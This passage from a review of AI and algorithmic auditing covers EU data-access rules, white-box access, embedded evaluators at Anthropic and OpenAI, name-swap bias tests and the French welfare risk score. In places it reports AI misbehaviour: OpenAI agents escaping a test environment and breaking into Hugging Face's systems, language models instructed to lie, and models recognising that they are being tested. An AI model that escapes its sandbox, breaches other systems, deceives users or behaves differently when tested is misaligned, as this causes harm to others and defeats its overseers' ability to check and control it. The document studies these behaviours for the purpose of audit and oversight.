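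The gaming argument deserves more weight when people can change what the system measures. Under the Dutch student grant rule, students could not change their age, but a student who knew that a short distance to the parents' home raised the risk score could have registered at an address further away. Gaming also requires people to know the rules, and a confidential audit does not reveal them to the public. An agency that fears gaming could therefore still admit an auditor and withhold the sensitive parts of the report from publication.

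### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has turned part of this dispute into a formal procedure. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a lender or a welfare office is outside it. Researchers can use the article to request data that a platform has not made public:

1. The researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters.
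2. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data for their project.
3. If they qualify, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment.
5. The regulator decides on the amendment within another 15 days.

The research must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what a platform does about them. These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so an audit of disparities can qualify.

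A platform can ask for an amendment only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to provide access or other data that would serve the purpose. The preamble adds that commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data the research needs. Under Article 40, security and secrecy are therefore mainly reasons to change how researchers get the data, for example by having them work in a secure environment, and only rarely reasons to deny it.

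This procedure became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The best-known disputes over Article 40 began earlier and concern a simpler right, access to platforms' public data. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. Neither case tested the trade-secret ground, but if platforms resist sharing public posts, they will probably resist requests for internal records more strongly.

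### The argument that queries are not enough

Article 40 mainly provides data. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit also needs a view inside the model, for several reasons.

An auditor can send only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and will tend to choose ones that come to mind. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and so find failures they would not have guessed. Queries also test the whole product rather than the model alone. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from a separate filter, in which case the auditor does not learn what the model would do if someone bypassed the filter.

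White-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model. If a dangerous ability returns after brief retraining on a few examples, the developer's safety training had only hidden it. An auditor who finds a failure through queries often can't tell what caused it, which makes it harder to fix. Training data and documentation can help the auditor find the cause and decide where to look for failures.

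Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against theft and leaks:

- *Technical*: the auditor runs analyses on the developer's servers through a special interface, without being able to copy the weights.
- *Physical*: the auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises.
- *Legal*: the auditor signs an agreement on confidentiality and permitted uses, much as financial auditors do.

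They also want auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from an auditor who could examine and retrain the model.

This is a convincing case that more access allows more kinds of tests. It does not show how much the extra access improves the answer to a particular question, which a company deciding whether to open up its model could reasonably ask.

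### Measuring what inside access adds

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in simulations. They varied three resources:

- *Access*: the auditor sees only the model's final output, or also the numerical scores behind it, or also the activations in its hidden layers. These are the intermediate results that the model computes on the way from input to output.
- *Data*: how many queries or transcripts the auditor has.
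- *Compute*: how large a neural network, called a probe, the auditor trains to do the audit.

For three audit tasks, they trained probes with every combination of the three resources, 64 times each with different random starting points, and tested them on cases with known answers. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

The probe had to estimate a fairness gap, measured as the absolute difference between two groups' average predictions (the absolute statistical parity difference). The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave them a wide range of gaps. The auditor had between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, split evenly between the two groups.

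Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and with a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Access helped most when the auditor had many queries and a small probe. Some of those probes had only one or two neurons per layer, though, so this benefit may be an artefact of the design.

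An auditor can measure a fairness gap without the model's weights, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs the auditor can already see. With four queries, two from each group, each group's measured approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If an auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's and both rates are near 50%, the 95% margin is about 20 points with 50 queries per group. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 queries per group. An auditor who wants to measure a disparity would therefore do better to negotiate for a higher query limit than for the weights.

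When an auditor submits a test application, a dishonest lender could return the model's result for a different, more convenient application. To simulate this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the most similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence, and reported the model's response to that input instead. The probe had to distinguish these swapped responses from genuine ones.

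The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone doesn't show which application produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the numerical score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Together, these gains raise the average to about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

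The simulated lender also used a simple deception, reporting real activations from the wrong input. A more determined lender might invent activations to match the query. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing activations to be harder than changing a single answer, but an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to catch it. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would avoid the problem.

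The third task was to detect lies. The team used four existing language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

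Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for an auditor without access to hidden layers, but only 0.06 for an auditor with access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

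Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers continued to help, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that required access to one layer would therefore suit some models better than others.

| Task | Gain from inside access | Gain from more data | Gain from a larger probe |
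|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (average error) | 1 to 3 points lower | 4 to 10 points lower, with a reasonably large probe | 2 to 10 points lower |
| Checking whether answers are genuine (AUROC) | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries | Rarely any |
| Detecting lies (AUROC) | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each deeper layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

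### New kinds of lie

The lie detectors did much worse on lies unlike those in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested them on three other kinds. In the first, the model pretends not to know an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gives a similar user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the second kind, detectors with 3,000 transcripts did no better than guessing (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral).

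More data or access sometimes made lie detection worse. As detectors with hidden-layer access received more transcripts, they kept improving on familiar lies, but beyond about 560 transcripts they got worse at detecting new lies. On the "different answer" lies, auditors scored highest when they saw only word probabilities, and slightly lower when they also saw hidden layers.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. On Llama, the score fell least for lies about self-description, where the hidden instructions can also include an instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for auditors, because a company could truthfully report that a detector scores 0.98 in tests even if it misses the lies that matter most in use.

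### Limits of the simulations

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and three small hidden layers. One input was group membership, which the auditor could always see and choose, but a real lender's model usually has no such input. The auditor's queries also came from the same population that defined the true gap, so the audit avoided the large errors that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found when the two populations differed. The fairness probe learned from 1,155 similar models with known gaps, and an auditor of a single lender has no comparable set to train on.

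Some of the published comparisons use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the audits look better than a typical attempt would be. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The study is therefore more useful for judging which resource matters for a task than for predicting how accurate a real audit would be.

The study by Goyal and colleagues also doesn't refute Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. Its simulated auditors could read activations but could not retrain the models or calculate which inputs would break them, and those abilities are two of the strongest reasons for white-box access. Goyal and colleagues list access to weights and training data as future work.

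### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The companies with the most advanced models have started letting selected auditors work inside their offices. Pressure to allow this grew in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. No law required a fuller inquiry. The breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

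These terms made it hard to discover anything unexpected. Investigators were limited to a fixed list of questions written in advance, and without access to the model they could not test whether it would behave the same way again.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangement is the most generous so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and office space. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions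 in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November, shows roughly what such work involves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

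The redaction terms for this assessment were broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. As a result, much of the key evidence is missing from the published report. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the argument relies on evidence they cannot check.

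OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September 2026 the company published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The agreements it announced in November vary by assessor.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm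 something, Apollo can say so.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee worried about a project therefore can't easily tell Apollo privately. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but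 cannot publish results about such models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz considers close to contract work.

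| Arrangement | Team and time | What the company can redact | Other limits on the audit or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | Three people, six days | Any non-public information | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model |
| METR at Anthropic, research speed assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Any non-public information | METR can disclose redactions but not their content |
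| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Six people | Narrow categories set beforehand | METR can criticise redactions but not reveal their content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No published results on internal-only models |

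Of the auditor's rights, the right to say that a redaction has weakened the evidence is probably the most useful to readers. It doesn't reveal the secret, and it stops a company from making a report look more complete than it is. But it can't replace findings that the audit's scope kept the auditor from making, so the rules on scope matter at least as much as the rules on redaction.

### The case for and against embedding

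Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper gives several reasons for looking earlier and more widely. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public can query it. Risk also depends on company procedures that outsiders can't observe, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

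Outside researchers also benefit from talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help them find their blind spots. Von Arx criticised OpenAI's programme because only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke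 any authority it has granted.

Some of these objections have partial remedies. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Larger teams would help with the workload.

Embedded evaluators also lack a regulator's authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners if it dislikes their conclusions. METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to soften criticism. Without a law that guarantees access, embedding evaluators is a good way to collect evidence but does little to hold a company to account.

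Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public oversight, and simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest how embedded evaluators and independent auditors could divide the work. Independent auditors with enough queries can measure a disparity from outside, because the outputs contain most of the information they need. But they can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether they are querying the system that decides real cases, which an embedded evaluator could check.

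## Testing a system from outside with constructed cases

An independent auditor without records or access to a model's internals can still test it by submitting details of invented people and examining the outputs. The auditor chooses each invented person's subgroup, so the test does not require existing group labels. However, the invented people may not resemble those the system actually handles.

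### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name or a dialect. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two decisions must be due to the signal. Economists devised the method to test human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). A later team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

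Auditors of language models use many other signals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) states the user's age, gender and birthplace in eight versions of each request for advice. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase about the patient to a medical case and compares the urgency score with the original's. The choice of signal can determine the result. Earlier research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that models made covertly racist decisions from dialect alone, so an auditor who states the user's race and finds no effect has not ruled out an effect of dialect.

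A paired test measures the effect of the signal when everything else stays the same. It does not measure the total disparity between real groups, which also depends on how the groups differ in the system's other inputs. Suppose the lender that approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B never feeds names into its model, and the whole gap comes from length of employment. An auditor who swaps the names on an application will find no effect, even though the gap is 15 points. A test that changed only the taxpayer's race would presumably have missed the disparity in American tax audits for the same reason. Paired tests are therefore better evidence of direct discrimination than of disparate impact.

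A paired test can also detect an effect that does not occur when the system is used in practice. If a model favours some names but an employer removes names from résumés before running the model, applicants' names do not affect their results. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias, however, because the prose of a résumé can reveal its author's group.

### What recent tests of names found

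OpenAI published an early large study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's replies in October 2024. Its researchers took real requests, varied the user's name and had a second language model compare the replies. They reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The models they tested are long out of date, but the researchers had real requests, which outside auditors usually lack.

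Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American entry-level job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

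GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = **2.12 percentage points**

in favour of White names. Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the gap, which makes the design precise. The 95% margin here is about 0.3 points, whereas with two unrelated sets of candidates of the same size it could be as large as 0.9.

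No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model.

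*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no statistically significant differences in 36 comparisons across fields, groups and formats, after correction for the number of comparisons. The comparisons were planned before data collection. The study sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. In hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 points in their favour.

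The two studies are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models, so a 1-point gap in one of them would move the pooled figure by only 0.2 points, and they used just 12 basic profiles in each field. Both studies suggest that name effects in recent models are small when the prompt is short and the model answers without reasoning first. An employer's own software may use a longer prompt, which neither study tested, or let the model reason. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason in a small exploratory rerun in one field, the difference in ratings between Black and White names moved closer to zero.

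### When a model recognises the test

Models often identify four identical job applications under different names as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. In open-ended answers, the models described the obvious tests as checks for bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all the candidates equal in every such test. But they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may show only that the models detected the identical content.

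To disguise the test, the researchers gave the four candidates profiles of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list. The models' responses then identified it, unprompted, as a bias test only 2% of the time. A single request in a disguised test can't reveal an effect, so the auditor has to estimate it across many requests.

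The order of the list affected the ranking at least as much as the names did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. On a standardised scale, this effect was about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. An auditor who always listed the White-named candidate first would have mistaken the effect of order for racial bias.

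Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one check, a change of wording seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that subset happened to have weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to find out what their method could detect. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Any auditor who reports finding no bias should run such a check, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the system is fair or the test was too weak to detect bias.

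### Test accounts and donated data

Auditors create test accounts, also called sock puppets, for invented users when a platform responds to a person's history, because a single input is not enough to test it. In a paired test, for example, they run two accounts for weeks with the same behaviour but a different stated gender, and record which job adverts each one sees. The auditor controls everything the account does, but a new account has none of the years of clicks and contacts that shape what a real user sees.

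With data donation, real users pass on their own records, for example by installing a browser add-on that saves what a platform shows them. The records reflect actual use, and donors can choose to state their own ethnicity or religion. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and few donors will come from small groups. A project with 1,500 donors will include about 15 people from a group that makes up 1% of users. Donors also differ from each other in many ways, so donated data can show a disparity without showing whether group membership caused it.

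Outside testers also face legal risks. Platforms' terms of service commonly prohibit fake accounts and automated data collection, and a company can close the accounts of testers who break these terms or sue them for breach of contract. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch used donated data to study which posts Instagram showed people. It ended the project in 2021 after Instagram's owner, now called Meta, objected that the project broke the platform's terms. Zaccour and colleagues cite the case as an example of corporate pressure stopping an audit completely.

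Criminal liability is a smaller danger in the United States than it once seemed. In 2020, in a case brought by researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites, a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly the following year. Neither ruling prevents a civil lawsuit, which can be expensive even for a tester who wins. In 2024 a group of AI researchers asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

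Some tests break other laws. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement on a loan application to a federally insured bank is a crime. People testing lenders have therefore mostly stopped at the enquiry stage, before a scoring model makes its decision. In Europe, an auditor who collects donated data must also follow the GDPR, and a donor's feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

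### Rebuilding the French benefits model

An auditor who can't query a system can sometimes rebuild it from documents. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates a risk score every month for each of more than 13 million households and uses it to decide whom to investigate. Its investigators can visit homes unannounced and count toothbrushes to check how many people live there.

Getting the code took years. According to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, CNAF answered a request in 2021 with code whose variables it had blacked out, which hid how the system scored people. CNAF argued that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together false files. In late 2022 campaigners persuaded the French commission on access to administrative documents that CNAF should release earlier versions of the code. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net then analysed those versions,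 as did Lighthouse Reports together with the newspaper *Le Monde*.

The model is simple enough to run by hand. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains that the version used from 2014 to 2020 had 33 variables, such as income, age and months since the last email to the agency. Each answer adds a number between −0.81 and +0.89. If *x* is the total, the risk score is

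score = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Of the households that the model selected for investigation, 89% had a score of 0.6 or more, so the journalists used 0.6 as an approximate threshold.

The curve is steepest in the middle, so the same event changes some people's scores more than others'. Adding 0.33 to the total raises a score of 0.52 to 0.60, which may trigger an investigation, but raises a score of 0.05 only to 0.07. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* calls this a double penalty. A separation or a house move carries almost no risk for a well-off family, but can push a family on minimum benefits over the threshold.

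La Quadrature du Net invented five households with two children each and varied only work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. The wealthiest household scored far lower than those on minimum benefits or with a disabled worker. Single parents also scored high, although the model had no variable for single parenthood. One variable counted the months the parents had worked in the past year, which is at most 24 for a couple and 12 for a single parent. In France, 80% of single parents are women. Lighthouse found an average score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who worked and received disability benefits.

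These results show how the old models treated particular combinations of answers. The auditors had the formula, so they avoided the extra error that Zaccour and colleagues found when auditors had to train a replica. But they did not have the results of individual investigations, so they could not compare false positive rates between groups. They also could not test for ethnic disparities. The agency's totals supported one finding, because in 2015 single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of claimants would predict.

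CNAF released the code of its current model only on 15 January 2026. Five days later, ten organisations joined the 15 already asking France's highest administrative court to ban the scoring, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the coalition had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects. The outside audit had indicated such effects two years earlier, without using any records of individual claimants.

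Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for investigation. La Quadrature du Net notes that Lighthouse's journalists had data on the people targeted as well as the formula. This let them run real people's records through the model instead of guessing which combinations of answers were typical. In 2023 they reported that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

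### Test inputs and real users

Real records matter because a system's overall error rate depends on who uses it. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of ordinary inputs and 20% of inputs in one dialect. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each kind of input:

| Share of inputs in the dialect | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, in a balanced test set | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% | 11% |
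| 10% | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% | 3.8% |
| 1%, in real traffic | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% | 2.18% |

The system's overall error rate is 2.18%, so an auditor who reports the 11% as that rate overstates it fivefold. But if the company reports only the overall rate, it conceals that the system errs ten times as often for one group as for everyone else.

The balanced set is still the right choice for measuring the system's error rate on the dialect. A random sample of 1,000 real inputs would contain only about 10 in the dialect, and the 95% margin on the error rate for those inputs would be about 25 points. With 500 dialect inputs, the margin is 3.5 points. The auditor can then report the two rates separately, and calculate the overall rate if the company discloses how much of its traffic is in the dialect.

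Weighting can't fix unrealistic inputs. If the auditor's dialect sentences come from a textbook, and the system makes errors on 10% of those but on 20% of what speakers really type, the audit will report half the real error rate for that group, however it weights the results. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues similarly got large errors when they borrowed test cases from the wrong population. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors with different sets of inputs pool their summary statistics, which should cover more of the real population than any one set. This helps only if at least one auditor has realistic inputs from the group.

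Lighthouse's average scores for French families have a related weakness. For each type of family, the journalists calculated the lowest and highest possible totals and averaged the score over the range between them. This treats every total as equally common, but real families probably cluster in part of the range. The averages show which profiles the model tends to disadvantage, but not how many real families it flagged.

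### Choosing test cases that narrow the estimate

Running test inputs costs money, and companies limit how many queries outsiders can send. Goyal and colleagues found that the number of queries matters more than inside access for estimating a fairness gap, so auditors have good reason to learn as much as they can from each query. Several methods published in 2026 use the answers so far to choose the next test or to decide when to stop.

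Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measure the difference between two groups in AUROC, which is how reliably a system scores a true case above a false one. Their method works as follows:

1. Query the system on a small starting set.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both approximately reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest.
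3. Query the system on the inputs where the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest gaps are close enough, and report the midpoint.

The table compares the method with random sampling balanced across groups. It shows how many queries each needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a tolerance.

| System audited | Tolerance | Adaptive method | Balanced random sampling |
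|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector, made biased on purpose | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector, made biased on purpose | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a system with a severe planted gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is closer to what an auditor would encounter, and the saving there was at most fivefold. Its true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who accepted an error of 0.05 could not distinguish it from zero. For roughly the first 100 queries, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling.

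The method saves queries to the system, but the auditor still needs about as much data as before, because it chooses from a pool of some 50,000 texts with known group labels and correct answers, which the auditor must build. Retraining the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power. The interval between the smallest and largest gap contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small stand-ins. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the system differs this much from the stand-ins.

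A simpler way to reduce the number of queries is to sample as usual and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), this took fewer than 250 queries on average to test for statistical parity on one dataset, compared with a fixed budget of 4,000. Comparing true positive rates on the same data took about 2,500 to 2,750 queries. Stopping early can also make the conclusion less reliable, according to the paper.

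### A guarantee that holds whenever testing stops

An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after every result and stops at the first significant one will eventually report a failure in a good system. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor sets a standard, such as 90% correct answers for every subgroup above a minimum size, and starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, the auditor picks a subgroup and bets that the system falls short of the standard for that subgroup.

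Suppose the auditor bets that the system is right on only 80% of inputs in the dialect. Each answer multiplies the money by

(probability of that answer at 80% accuracy) / (probability of that answer at 90% accuracy)

A wrong answer doubles the money, because 20% / 10% = 2. A right answer multiplies it by 80% / 90%, or about 0.89. If the system is 90% accurate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses the tests and whenever the testing stops. With the dialect's true error rate of 20%, an auditor might see 14 errors in 70 inputs. The money would then be 2¹⁴ × 0.889⁵⁶, or about 22 units, which is enough to conclude that the system fails the standard.

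In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reach a conclusion after 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also tried an automated auditor that had to learn where to look, using it on a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

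An audit can also end in a pass, which is weaker evidence than a failure. It means only that the auditor's search did not identify a failing subgroup within a budget fixed beforehand. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before that budget runs out. In their simulations, auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems with a real weakness. A pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the search strategy is certain to find any failing subgroup eventually.

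The method also does not estimate a disparity, because the auditor looks for hard cases. It covers only subgroups above a minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments, so it would not cover a dialect that makes up 1% of traffic. The auditor could lower the minimum but would then need a larger budget.

### Auditing many groups at once

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for the largest gap in approval rates between any two groups. With ten ethnic groups, there are 45 pairs to compare. Each query contains one person from every group, and the system's owner returns only the differences between the decisions they receive. With two groups, the answer is +1 if only the person from group A gets a loan, −1 if only the person from group B does, and 0 if both get the same decision.

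The average of these answers is the statistical parity difference. The lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so a random pair gives +1 with probability 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, and −1 with probability 0.40 × 0.45, or 18%. The average is therefore 33% − 18%, or 15 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two approval rates.

The auditor starts with every pattern of answers that the owner's type of model could produce, and removes those that contradict the answers so far. It sends a query only if the remaining patterns disagree about it. With a probability set in advance, the final pattern is wrong for at most a share ε of the possible combinations of people. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the number of queries needed is at most about

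min(*s*, *d*/ε)

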